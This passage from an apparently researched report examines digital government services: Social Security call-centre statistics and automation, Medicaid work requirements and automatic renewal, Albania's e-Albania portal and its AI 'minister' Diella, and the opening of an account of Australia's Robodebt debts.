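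The SSA and Warren both claimed the audit as a victory. The agency's press release opened with the auditors' finding that its published figures were accurate, meaning that the SSA had calculated them correctly by its own definition. Warren said that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had lied about waiting times. Her staff had made test calls in June 2025 and waited an average of 105 minutes. In the full records, the average wait for callers who stayed on hold that month was 64.5 minutes, well below her figure but nearly five times the published 13.3.

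People outside the agency could have done this arithmetic more easily in March 2025, when the SSA's website gave 13 extra measures, including the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. By August it published only the average speed of answer and the number of calls employees handled, with comparisons to earlier years. Bisignano told lawmakers that the SSA had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. The auditors were told that the choices reflected what successive leaders thought most important for the public, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year.

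### Calls without service and answers without a survey

No version of the average includes callers who never got through. About 25 million of the 94 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service. Callers hung up while on hold, missed their callback, heard a busy message, or were still waiting when the SSA cancelled the day's remaining callbacks. One person may have made several of these calls, so the figure is not a count of people. The number of calls abandoned in the queue fell during the year, from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September.

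Between May and September, 3.8 million callers also hung up in the automated menu before they reached a queue, without answering a prompt or completing a task.

Less is known about the 35 million calls that automation handled. Callers who speak to an employee can take a survey afterward, and 87 percent of those who answered the relevant question said the first contact had resolved their issue. Callers who deal only with the automated system get no such survey. They can leave feedback on the SSA's website, but that form covers every kind of service. The SSA counts these callers as served because they used the system and did not go on to an employee.

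It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot's answers are right. The SSA reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems, but the auditors did not audit the platform or test its answers. A system limited to 74 questions has less room for error than one that will discuss anything, but it could still mislead someone like Rosa, the cleaner with back pay, by giving only the standard answer. A useful test would put the same realistic cases to the chatbot and to SSA employees.

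### The agency's results for 2026

The SSA's case begins with the 68 million callers it served in fiscal 2025, 65 percent more than the year before, which implies about 41 million in fiscal 2024. Automation handled roughly 3.6 million calls in 2024 and 34.7 million in 2025, so it accounts for the entire increase. Employees seem to have served fewer people than before, about 33 million compared with 37 or 38 million. These figures are rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data, and because until April 2025 the SSA counted each automated response separately, so a caller who asked two questions may count twice. Even so, millions of people with a simple request probably no longer had to wait for an employee.

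In October 2026 the SSA said its performance in fiscal 2026 was the best in its history. The average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and no caller had heard a busy message for six months. Automation handled 40 percent of calls. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which summarises the agency's release, visitors to field offices waited over 30 percent less than in 2024. Initial disability claims took 40 days less to process, and the wait for an appeal hearing was 72 days shorter. People completed 571 million transactions online, up 30 percent in two years.

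The way the SSA counts callbacks cannot explain the faster disability decisions. These faster decisions are the strongest part of the agency's case, because a person who is too ill to work may have no income while waiting for a decision.

Some of the other comparisons depend on the starting point. Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that the telephone wait had fallen by 89 percent to under 5 minutes, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026). He was comparing May 2026 with the worst month on record, which the audit dates to November 2023. Compared with May 2025, when the average was 11.6 minutes, the wait had still fallen by more than half.

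The backlog of disability claims is harder to interpret. The agency said in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (December 2025) that the backlog had fallen by 33 percent from a peak of 1.26 million, which leaves about 840,000. The October 2026 figure was 911,000. If both figures cover the same types of claims, the backlog grew again during 2026. A backlog can also shrink because fewer people apply, as happened after the earlier closings, so its size alone is a poor measure of access. The October results include no estimate of how many eligible people claimed.

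### The dispute over offices and reassigned staff

Bisignano has said that no field office has closed (ABC News, *After long waits at the Social Security Administration*, 2026). *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano's vow* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a month later Democratic senators demanded answers about closures and accused him of turning people away. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as closed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describes offices so short of staff that they shut their doors to visitors for anywhere from hours to months. Such an office is still on the SSA's list, but people nearby have to go to other offices, and Deshpande and Li's results suggest that crowding at those offices would deter some of them from applying.

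The two sides also measure different waits, so their claims can both be true. The SSA reported in December 2025 that visitors with an appointment waited six minutes on average once they arrived. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities cites a Washington Post report from the same month that appointments were taking longer to get.

Critics have objected most persistently to the reassignments. When the SSA first moved field office staff to the phones, in July 2025, it said the move was temporary and would not disrupt local services. A field office worker and union representative in Staten Island told Michigan Public (2025) that staff there now seemed to be doing the work of 10 to 15 people. Another critic of the plan told Government Executive (2025) that new identity checks were sending more people to the offices just as the agency was moving staff to the phones.

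In February 2026 the SSA also told employees who normally process benefits to answer calls. A union spokesman feared that claims would pile up, according to Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026). Twelve Democrats in Congress objected that the employees had received only hours of training. The agency replied that they were trained for the types of calls they handled and had technical support. There is some reason to share the union's concern, because after the earlier closings queues grew even at offices that had gained transferred employees. In December 2026, Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reported that the SSA was making hundreds of reassignments permanent to improve its telephone service.

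Opponents of the cuts have had little success in court. In October 2026 a court rejected a challenge over access for disabled people. The complaint contained no statistical evidence that the agency's actions had disproportionately affected them, according to *SSA sheds 7,000 jobs as court rejects disability access challenge* (Santiago, 2026). Such evidence is hard for claimants to gather. For their study, Deshpande and Li relied on 25 years of confidential SSA application records.

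## US Medicaid: online reporting and automatic renewal

The Medicaid health insurance programme uses computers both to collect proof from citizens and to find it in records the state already holds. In 2018 Arkansas made some recipients report their working hours through a website every month, and nearly 17,000 people had lost their insurance by December. The state got the same information for most recipients from its own files, so they never had to use the website. A similar work requirement starts in most of the country in January 2027. How many people lose coverage will depend partly on how much states can verify without asking recipients.

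### Reporting hours in Arkansas

Arkansas was the first state to make Medicaid depend on work. From June 2018 it required recipients aged 30 to 49 to work 80 hours a month, do an equivalent activity such as job training or community service, or show they were exempt, for example because of a disability. *Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas* (Musumeci, Rudowitz and Lyons, 2018) explains that people had to report on an online portal by the fifth of the following month unless the state had already exempted them. The portal was open only from 7am to 9pm, according to Families USA's *Red Tape Results in Thousands of Arkansans Losing Coverage*. Anyone who failed to comply or report for three months lost coverage and, as the campaign group Arkansas Advocates for Children and Families noted, could be locked out until the next calendar year.

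Arkansas's human services director, Cindy Gillespie, disputed that the internet was the only way to report, telling UALR Public Radio that people could already report by phone through their insurers, friends or registered helpers. The state's helpline began taking reports on 19 December 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. About 18,000 adults had lost coverage by the time a federal judge halted the programme in spring 2019, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020).

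### How many of them met the rule

Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, used telephone surveys of almost 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, half from 2016 and half from late 2018. Like Wu and Meyer in Indiana, they compared changes over time, setting those among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 against those in other age groups, and those in Arkansas against those in the other three states.

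The share of the target group with Medicaid or subsidised private insurance fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to these comparisons, and the share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points. The 13.2-point estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 3 to 23 points), but the state's count of removals implies a similar loss of about 12 points. Employment did not change significantly.

Employment had little room to rise, because nearly 97 percent of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it began. That percentage describes all low-income Arkansans of that age, so it does not mean that 97 percent of the removals were mistakes. Sommers and colleagues put the target group at 140,000 people, of whom about 4 percent, or 5,500, did not meet the rule in 2018. By a rough estimate, more than 11,000 of the 17,000 people removed met the rule or qualified for an exemption,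 even if the state removed all 5,500 who did not.

The true number may be lower. Respondents reported their own activities, only 14 percent of those contacted completed the survey, and some people may have lost coverage for other reasons, such as a higher income. The survey also counted any active job search as a qualifying activity, while the state counted at most 39 hours of it a month.

Many people did not know what the state required of them. A third of people in the age group who had Medicaid or subsidised insurance had heard nothing about the policy, and 44 percent of the target population were unsure whether it applied to them. Only about half of the respondents whom the state had told to report did so regularly. About a third of those who did not said they had no internet access. Even more, 22 people, said they did not meet the requirement, but their other answers showed that they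 all did. A caseworker going through the list of activities and exemptions with them might have corrected this mistake.

Most people covered by the policy did not have to report, because the state had already identified them as working or exempt. KFF (2018), a health-policy research organisation, counted 53,975 such people in November 2018, or 83 percent of those covered. Of the 10,768 who did have to report, 78 percent failed to report enough hours. All but 118 of these 8,426 people reported no work activity at all.

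The people who had to report probably included most of those who were not working, so the 78 percent figure partly reflects who was in that group. Arkansas also never tried the same rule with caseworkers instead of the portal, so nobody knows how many people would have stayed on the programme if they had reported to caseworkers. The work requirement created the need for proof, and the portal made that proof harder to provide.

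### How automatic renewal works

Medicaid recipients also have to renew their coverage periodically, usually once a year until now. Since 2014 federal rules have told states to try this first without contacting the person. Officials call it *ex parte* renewal, from a legal term for a procedure that involves only one party. It has five steps:

1. Before the renewal date, the state gathers recent information from sources such as employers' wage reports, Social Security, unemployment insurance, food stamp files and its own case records.
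2. It compares the information with the eligibility rules for that person. The income figures need not agree exactly with what the person last reported. If the limit is $1,800 a month, and someone who reported $1,500 now has wages of $1,650, they still qualify.
3. If the records show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and sends a notice explaining what it relied on. The person has to respond only if something in the notice is wrong.
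4. If the records are missing, or show an income above the limit, the state sends a form that it has partly filled in. Most people have at least 30 days to return it with any proof the state requests.
5. If the form does not come back, coverage ends. This is a procedural denial, even if the person was eligible throughout.

The state can therefore approve someone from records alone, but it must give them a chance to reply before removing them. This helps people whose records are misleading. Back wages paid to Rosa, the cleaner, would make her income look too high, but the state would have to ask her about them before ending her coverage.

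Automatic renewal has its own errors. Wage reports can be months old, so a state may renew someone who has since found a better-paid job. An empty wage record could mean either that someone has no income or that their employer pays them in cash.

### The renewals of 2023 and 2024

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the federal government gave states extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid, so states removed hardly anyone for three years. The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states then had to review the eligibility of more than 90 million people.

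By September 2024, states had renewed coverage for about 56 million people and removed more than 25 million. About 69 percent of the removals were procedural. Many people later returned, so total enrolment fell by much less than 25 million.

Arizona and North Carolina did the great majority of their renewals automatically from existing records, while Texas renewed only a small share of people this way. The share of completed reviews that ended in removal from Medicaid ranged from about 12 percent in North Carolina to 57 percent in Montana. Automation explains only part of that range, because states had different income limits and some first reviewed people they expected to be ineligible.

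Some procedural denials are justified, because some people ignore the form after finding a job with health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, set out the new work requirement in *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). In that rule, CMS reports that about 12 percent of people recently lost coverage for procedural reasons at an annual renewal, and it assumes that about half of them still qualified.

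### The error that removed eligible children

In 2023 many states found that their software was doing the second step of automatic renewal wrongly. Federal rules require a separate decision for each person because income limits can differ within a family. Children usually have a higher limit than their parents. The software tested the household as a unit, and if it could not renew one member automatically, it sent a form for everyone.

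A hypothetical mother and her two children have an income of $3,500 a month. The Medicaid limit is $3,000 for the mother and $4,500 for the children, and the wage records are correct. A system that checks each person's eligibility separately renews the children and asks the mother for more information, while one that checks the household as a whole renews nobody and sends one form. The mother knows she earns too much to qualify, so she doesn't return it. All three lose their insurance, although the state's records show that the children qualify.

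At the end of August 2023, CMS told all states to check for the fault. Three weeks later it announced that 30 states had reported the fault, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. States also had to stop procedural removals of the people affected until they could prevent the error.

The software repeated the mistake for every family in the same position, which also made the mistake easier to correct. Once CMS had described the fault, a state could search its records for people removed because of it and restore their coverage without waiting for each family to appeal. It was harder to undo the effects of appointments or prescriptions that families had gone without in the meantime.

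The correction depended on officials noticing the fault, and the software gave families little help in noticing it themselves. A letter saying that the family had not returned a form would have been accurate, but the mother would not have learned from it that the state should never have asked about her children.

### The work requirement from January 2027

A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 brings back the work requirement on a much larger scale. It covers about 20 million adults, mainly those who gained eligibility when states expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. According to CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), 43 states and the District of Columbia must apply it. The design differs from Arkansas's in several ways:

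| | Arkansas, 2018 | National requirement, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 30 to 49 at first | 19 to 64 |
| Ways to comply | 80 hours a month of work or similar activities | 80 hours a month, half-time study, or income of at least $580 a month |
| Checks | Monthly reports, unless exempt from reporting | At application and usually every six months, or more often if a state chooses |
| Ways to send proof | Online, with a state phone line added later | Online, by phone, by post or in person |
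| After removal | Possible lockout until the next calendar year | May reapply at any time |

Under the CMS rule, states must look for evidence in existing records before asking the person for it. A state first checks, where it can, whether the person is exempt, for example as the parent of a child under 14 or because of serious illness. If not, it looks for any way the person might meet the requirement. It must use wage and payroll data, food stamp records, its own case files and the past 12 months of medical claims. Where privacy law allows, it must also use enrolment records from state colleges. If a job no longer appears in the wage data, the state must check whether the person complies in another way before contacting them.

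The income test should make this easier, because wage records are more likely to show pay than hours. The $580 threshold equals 80 hours of pay at the federal minimum wage, so someone who earns $20 an hour reaches it after 29 hours.

If the records are inconclusive, the state sends the person a notice and allows 30 days to reply. CMS expects states to verify 56 percent of the people due for renewal from data, leaving 8.8 million who will have to send something in. At two hours each time, twice a year, that comes to 35 million hours of paperwork a year. The 56 percent comes from ordinary renewals in 2025, so CMS is assuming that states can find evidence of work, study or illness about as easily as evidence of continuing eligibility. Arkansas verified a larger share from data in November 2018, but for a narrower age group and with different exemptions.

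States have hired contractors for much of the work of building these searches. Liss and Pradhan (2026), in *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*, report that states are paying the consulting firm Deloitte and other vendors millions of dollars to change their eligibility systems. In plans from 21 states, CMS found expected costs of $1 million to $47 million each, averaging $12.2 million. It estimates that the initial changes will cost $660 million nationwide, of which the federal government would pay 90 percent. CMS published the detailed rule only seven months before the deadline. In *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026), experts and advocates say the rule upended months of preparation.

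None of these searches requires a language model. Under the CMS rule, a program can fetch the records through a direct connection between databases, or an employee can look them up by hand.

### How many people may lose coverage

CMS expects the requirement to reduce enrolment by 2.3 million in fiscal year 2027 and by 3.1 to 3.3 million in each later year, about 15 percent of the adults in the affected group. In this estimate, 74 percent of adults remain after the main exemptions and hardship exceptions, and CMS assumes that 12 percent of them will not meet the requirement. It assumes that another 7 percent of people will lose coverage because of missing or inadequate paperwork, even though they comply or qualify for an exception.

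Twelve percent of 74 percent is about 9 percent of the whole group. Procedural denials would account for the other 6 or so of the 15 percentage points, about two-fifths of the expected losses. On these rounded figures, well over a million people would lose Medicaid without having failed the work requirement. Some of them may not reply because they have other insurance.

More frequent checks would cause more eligible people to drop out. If 5.5 percent drop out at each check, about 11 percent will have dropped out after two checks and about 20 percent after four. CMS uses similar figures for states that check twice or four times a year, then halves them to exclude people who would have dropped out at ordinary renewals anyway. In Indiana, too, the programmes that checked people most often had the largest losses.

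The Congressional Budget Office estimates that 5.3 million more people will be uninsured by 2034, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. CMS estimates how many people will leave Medicaid, but not how many of them will find other insurance.

CMS also expects large benefits because it assumes that 1.0 to 4.4 million people will take up work or another qualifying activity, depending on how strictly states apply the rule. The coverage estimate leaves this out, so the losses could be smaller if it happens. The evidence from Arkansas is discouraging, though Sommers and colleagues could not rule out a modest effect on employment. CMS did not use the Arkansas results in its enrolment estimate because it considered the earlier programmes too different.

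These projections assumed that most states would begin removing people in January 2027. On 13 November 2026, CMS let states wait until July. All states must still check who meets the work requirement from January, but those that choose the delay will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing to meet it. According to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), many people who could not navigate the rules would therefore keep or gain coverage for the time being.

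States have until 11 December to choose whether to delay coverage losses under the Medicaid work rule, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026). Casolo (2026) reported in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* that four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the delay by 20 November.

### People whom the records miss

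When he announced the delay, Dan Brillman, the CMS official in charge of Medicaid, said that people whom the data shows to be working or exempt "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it". Arkansas's experience supports his view that people should be spared reporting where possible, since most people covered by the policy there never had to report, and most of those who did have to report failed to do so.

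One objection is that asking for paperwork can expose people who no longer qualify, because they are unlikely to respond. CMS makes this point about people who enrolled fraudulently. But if half of those who lose coverage for procedural reasons are still eligible, as CMS assumes, the paperwork removes about as many eligible people as ineligible ones. Better data can identify ineligible people without removing eligible ones.

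A harder problem is that some people leave few records. Someone who cares for a disabled parent at home has no employer to report the work, and CMS accepts that such a person may have no documents either. Illness is easier to find in the data, but only once a doctor has treated it. Nebraska, which started its work requirement early, in May 2026, compiled a list of diagnosis and procedure codes nearly 300 pages long to identify people who are medically exempt, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The list cannot identify a sick person whose claims contain none of the codes, and an applicant without insurance may be too ill to work but unable to pay for the appointment that would prove it.

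Until the end of 2027, states may generally accept a person's own account when the data lacks the necessary information. At least six states plan to demand documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). From January 2028, all states must generally ask for documents when these are reasonably available and accept other information when they are not. The decision for a carer without paperwork will then depend on what other information her state considers sufficient.

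## Albania: closing the counters to stop bribery

Albania's government steered people away from the counter because some officials there took bribes, whereas the American agencies wanted to save money, shorten queues or check eligibility. In May 2022 Albania stopped accepting most applications in person and moved them to a single website, e-Albania. In September 2025 the government named the site's AI assistant, Diella, a minister and promised that this would end corruption in public tenders. Three months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the agency that runs e-Albania and Diella of rigging tenders.

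### How a clerk sells a permit

In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the economist Robert Klitgaard summarized the conditions for bribery as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. A clerk has a monopoly when no other office can issue the document. Discretion lets the clerk decide whether the papers are complete and which file to take first. Accountability is weak because both sides hide the payment, and an applicant who complains may need the same clerk again next year.

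Suppose a shopkeeper loses €40 for every day she waits for a permit, and the clerk can issue it today or, without breaking any rule, in ten days. Any bribe below €400 leaves her better off than waiting, and the clerk asks for €100. Getting caught would cost the clerk €20,000 in lost pay, but if only one bribe in a thousand is detected, the average cost of taking one is €20. If one in a hundred were detected, the average cost would be €200, more than the bribe itself.

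When a portal issues a birth certificate straight from the register, no clerk can delay it to get a bribe. When an official still has to examine the application, the portal can record when it arrived and who handled it, which makes favouritism easier to detect. But the official can still find fault with the papers or leave the file alone until the applicant gets in touch. The case for a portal is therefore stronger for routine documents than for decisions that need judgment, such as who owns a disputed strip of land.

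When Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that the land registry would close to the public, he told its staff that they could no longer choose whom to serve, according to Euronews Albania's *Cadaster offices to shut down*. The newspaper Koha also reported him saying that impartiality is hard in a small country where so many people are related.

### What moved online

From 1 May 2022, e-Albania offered 1,225 services and only 5 percent of public services remained at the counters, according to Albanian Daily News' *1225 Services Provided Online in Albania Since May 1*. The government later closed the agency that had run its one-stop shops, where people could deal with several institutions at once. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) took over that agency's role in addition to running the portal.

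The share of services online overstated how much had moved online. The Albanian think tank IDM (2023) pointed out that the figure excluded services that central government does not deliver. About 63 percent of the services on the portal were at the two lowest levels of a United Nations scale, where a website mainly provides information. WeBER's *PAR Monitor Report Albania* (2025) checked seven common services and found that people still had to register vehicles in person. The portal offered online payment for property and business registration, but the payment function usually did not work.

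Albania delivered 17 million services online in 2025, up from 15.2 million the year before, according to SCAN TV's *Albania exceeds expectations in digitalization*. How much time this saves is less certain. In a 2021 presentation, e-Albania's *Designing e services from a users perspective*, the government credited its online business services with saving 194 years over 1.7 million applications, which is almost exactly one hour per application, counting every hour of the year. The presentation's figures for farming services, ten years saved over 93,000 applications, give nearly the same result. The government seems to have assumed, rather than measured, a saving of one hour per application for every service, which is plausible for a trip to an office and a queue.

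### Did people pay fewer bribes?

Surveys before the closure gave the government reason to act. In both 2016 and 2018, 7 percent of people who had asked a public institution for a service said someone had requested or hinted at a bribe. In 2020, 9 percent said so. IDM reports that about a third of the 2020 cases involved the land registry and 13 percent involved the road transport directorate.

Nobody seems to have repeated that survey after the counters closed, but opinion polls for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also cover bribes. In UNDP's *Trust in Governance 2020 Opinion Poll Report*, the share of Albanians who said they had paid a bribe for a central government service rose from 19 percent in 2019 to 32 percent in 2020. The counters were still open then, so such figures can change a lot for reasons other than the closure. In UNDP's *Opinion Poll 2023* (2024), which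 covers the first full year after the closure, about 30 percent of people who had received local government services said they had paid a bribe to local officials. Bribery was clearly still common, but this local figure doesn't show whether it rose or fell in central government.

More recent surveys suggest that bribery has risen, though their questions differ. SELDI's *Bribery Rises in Albania as Citizens Reject Corruption in Principle* reports that 59 percent of citizens said they had given a bribe in 2025, an increase of about 19 percent since 2023. Among businesses, the share agreeing that extra payments to officials are common rose from 41 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. The Albanian Daily News headline *50% of Businesses Pay Bribes to Public Administration* misstates this result, because businesses were asked whether such payments are common, and a firm that has never paid a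 bribe could agree after reading about a scandal.

The surveys show no sign of the large drop in bribery that the government's promises implied, but this doesn't prove that the portal failed. A driver may get her certificate online without paying a bribe and still bribe a doctor or a policeman, and a national survey would count her among those who paid bribes. A better test would track bribery in individual services. For example, the land registry moved fully online in July 2023, more than a year after most other offices, so a survey could have compared bribery there with bribery at offices that had already closed their counters.

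### A randomised test in India

Economists have run that kind of comparison on a different form of corruption in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state paid public works wages and pensions for poor people through post offices and village officials, some of whom claimed money in the names of people who never received it. Under a new system, recipients got a smartcard linked to their fingerprints, and a bank's local agent checked their identity and paid them in the village.

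For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million inhabitants. The cards came first to 112 subdistricts, and the other 45 waited about two years. Because the order was random, the waiting subdistricts showed what would have happened without the cards. The researchers measured leakage as the difference between what the government had paid out and what households said they had received.

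After two years, the cards handled only about half of the payments in the first group. Even so, workers there spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, about a fifth less time, and their weekly earnings from the works scheme were 24 percent higher. Government spending had not changed, so the extra money had previously gone to someone else. Leakage from the scheme fell by about two-fifths, without any loss of access. The time workers saved was by itself worth about as much as the system cost.

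A later experiment by the same economists had a worse result in the state of Jharkhand, which required a fingerprint from people collecting subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) found that the requirement by itself did not reduce leakage, and that people who had not previously registered an ID number lost 10 percent of their benefits. Most of the theft came from shopkeepers handing over less food than they recorded, which a fingerprint does not prevent.

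So digital delivery can reduce corruption substantially when it blocks the specific way officials take the money. Unlike e-Albania, the Andhra Pradesh card system required no digital skills from recipients, because an agent in the village operated the device, and it still let people without a card get paid the old way.

### People who cannot use the portal alone

Albania had good information about who would struggle with online services. In the 2020 survey that IDM cites, 74 percent of richer people had access to electronic services, compared with 43 percent of poor people. Access was 68 percent among people under 55 and 37 percent among older people. In 2021, fixed broadband penetration was 30 percent in towns and 8 percent in the countryside.

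Many of these people found someone to help. In UNDP's *Presentation of “Trust in Governance 2023” Opinion Poll Findings*, 45 percent of the portal's users managed on their own, but about a third usually or always needed help. Soon after the counters closed, older people were paying shops that displayed the e-Albania logo to use the portal for them, although AKSHI's rules did not allow the shops to display it. One customer paid 400 lek, a little over €3.

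Unlike an official who demands a bribe, a shop that charges this fee has no monopoly, so customers can go elsewhere and competition should keep the price low. The fee is still a charge for dealing with the state, and it falls mainly on old and poor people, who could once get the same help free from an honest clerk at a counter. Customers also usually have to trust a stranger with their personal details or login.

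Most Albanians nevertheless seem content with the change. In a survey of 1,026 adults for WeBER in February 2025, 67 percent agreed that services were easy to access online and about 31 percent disagreed; 61 percent agreed that services were easy to access in person. The survey reached people by phone and online, so it may have missed some of the people who have the most difficulty. Albania has also made some progress in reducing paperwork. A 2023 law forbids officials to ask for documents that the state already holds, and 57 percent of respondents said they had not had to supply any, though 34 percent said they had.

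The same law makes e-Albania the main point of access to public services, whereas some other countries guarantee an offline route. Estonia puts 99 percent of its services online but still lets people complete some, such as registering a vehicle, in person.

### The cyberattack of July 2022

Less than three months after the counters closed, hackers broke into the government's network. They copied data, encrypted files for ransom and ran software designed to wipe the systems. The government had to take its online services down. Almost three weeks later, AKSHI announced that 1,214 of the 1,225 services were working again, according to Albanian Daily News' *Most of e-Albania Online Services Are Accessible Again*.

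A clerk who takes bribes harms the people in one queue, and they may find a more honest official in another town, whereas a failure of the only channel affects everyone at once. If the government had kept staff and paper procedures ready, the offices could have taken over some of the work, at least for urgent documents. IDM concluded that the digital system had not been mature enough to justify closing the alternatives, and recommended reopening them.

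It was also hard to find anyone who would take responsibility for the failure. AKSHI said the hackers had entered through a system that someone else had bought with European Union money, and that AKSHI only hosted the servers. IDM found this odd, because AKSHI's legal duties included maintaining state databases and helping to keep them secure. Microsoft and the FBI provided most of the technical response.

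### Diella, from help desk to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people navigate e-Albania. By September it had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents, according to officials cited in Particle's *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. This was useful, but modest compared with the millions of services the portal delivers each year.

On 11 September 2025 Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. It was to take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free", according to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*. When Rama presented his government to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes.

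Opposition politicians called the appointment potentially unconstitutional. Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only citizens can sit in parliament. The president's decree avoided part of the problem by making Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a person still answers in law for what the system does. This is better for accountability than a software minister, which parliament cannot usefully question or dismiss, but it also means the title changes very little.

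There is no public sign that Diella has decided a tender. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW in 2026 that it was still unknown whether anyone had trained it as an independent system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) described a more limited plan, in which Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids. The government said that people would be able to audit Diella's decisions, but did not fully explain how it would oversee tenders. An actor has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, which the government denies.

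### The tenders behind the portal

AKSHI, which developed Diella, also buys large amounts of software and equipment. In December 2025 a court put its director and deputy director under house arrest. *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that decided in advance who would win the agency's contracts. The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million, none of them for Diella's development.

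Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), an article by the journalists' network BIRN, explains how the scheme allegedly worked. To set the maximum price for a contract, officials asked several companies for estimates and took the average. The same companies then competed for the contract, so they had an incentive to quote high. Officials also demanded security clearances for work that involved no classified information, which excluded cheaper rivals. One rival kept appealing, and in August 2025 men posing as investigators kidnapped him and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw.

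Klitgaard's conditions were present here too, at a level above the clerks. One agency controlled the contracts, its officials could choose the requirements, and secrecy made abuse hard to detect. Digitisation put more contracts, and more of the state's daily work, in that agency's hands. This does not show that the portal moved corruption from the clerks to the agency. Governments bought computers and roads corruptly long before they closed any counters, and nobody has shown that bribery at the counters fell. Citizens are less likely to notice a rigged tender than a bribe demanded at a counter, because the tender costs taxpayers money without necessarily delaying anyone's birth certificate.

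An AI minister that scored bids impartially would have prevented little of the alleged scheme. If the requirements excluded every company but one, it would still choose that company. It would also accept a price below an inflated ceiling unless someone had given it independent cost data, and it could not detect that a bidder had dropped his appeal because of a death threat. An AI system that looked for unusual requirements or prices across many tenders might help more, but someone outside AKSHI would have to configure it and receive its warnings.

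The case is still open, and none of the accused had been indicted by mid-August 2026. Police arrested the last fugitive, a businessman whom prosecutors call one of the group's central figures, on 26 August, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. On 12 October the former director spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office, according to headlines collected in fax.al's *Dosja Balluku, Erald Elezi dhe Gentian Gjyli dalin nga SPAK* (2026).

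## Australia and the Netherlands: wrongful debts on a mass scale

From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government scheme that critics named Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Over much the same period, the Dutch tax authority wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often a whole year's worth because of a small mistake. Australia had removed a check that officials used to make. In the Netherlands, officials still examined the files and judges still heard appeals, but this did not prevent the harm.

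### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what they earn each fortnight, which recipients reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office usually had only the total each employer had paid them over the year. Robodebt compared the two records and, when nobody had explained a difference, spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, acknowledges that it calculated some debts this way.

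A hypothetical casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office. She correctly tells Centrelink that she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed benefits. Under a simplified benefit rule, recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

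| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Cut after averaging | No benefit paid | A$450 |

The A$450 is half of the A$900 above the allowance. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to a debt of A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

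The benefit depends on when money was earned, which an annual total doesn't show. Averaging that total therefore produced errors mainly for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year. It gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it, so a mismatch between the two records is a good reason to ask the person about their income.

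From 2016 the agency sent people to a website to explain the difference. People who ignored the letter could receive a debt based on averaged income, and so could people who correctly confirmed their annual income. To disprove the debt, they needed payslips or bank statements showing what they had earned in each fortnight. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the scheme examined income as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Some people therefore had to find payslips from jobs they had left more than five years earlier.

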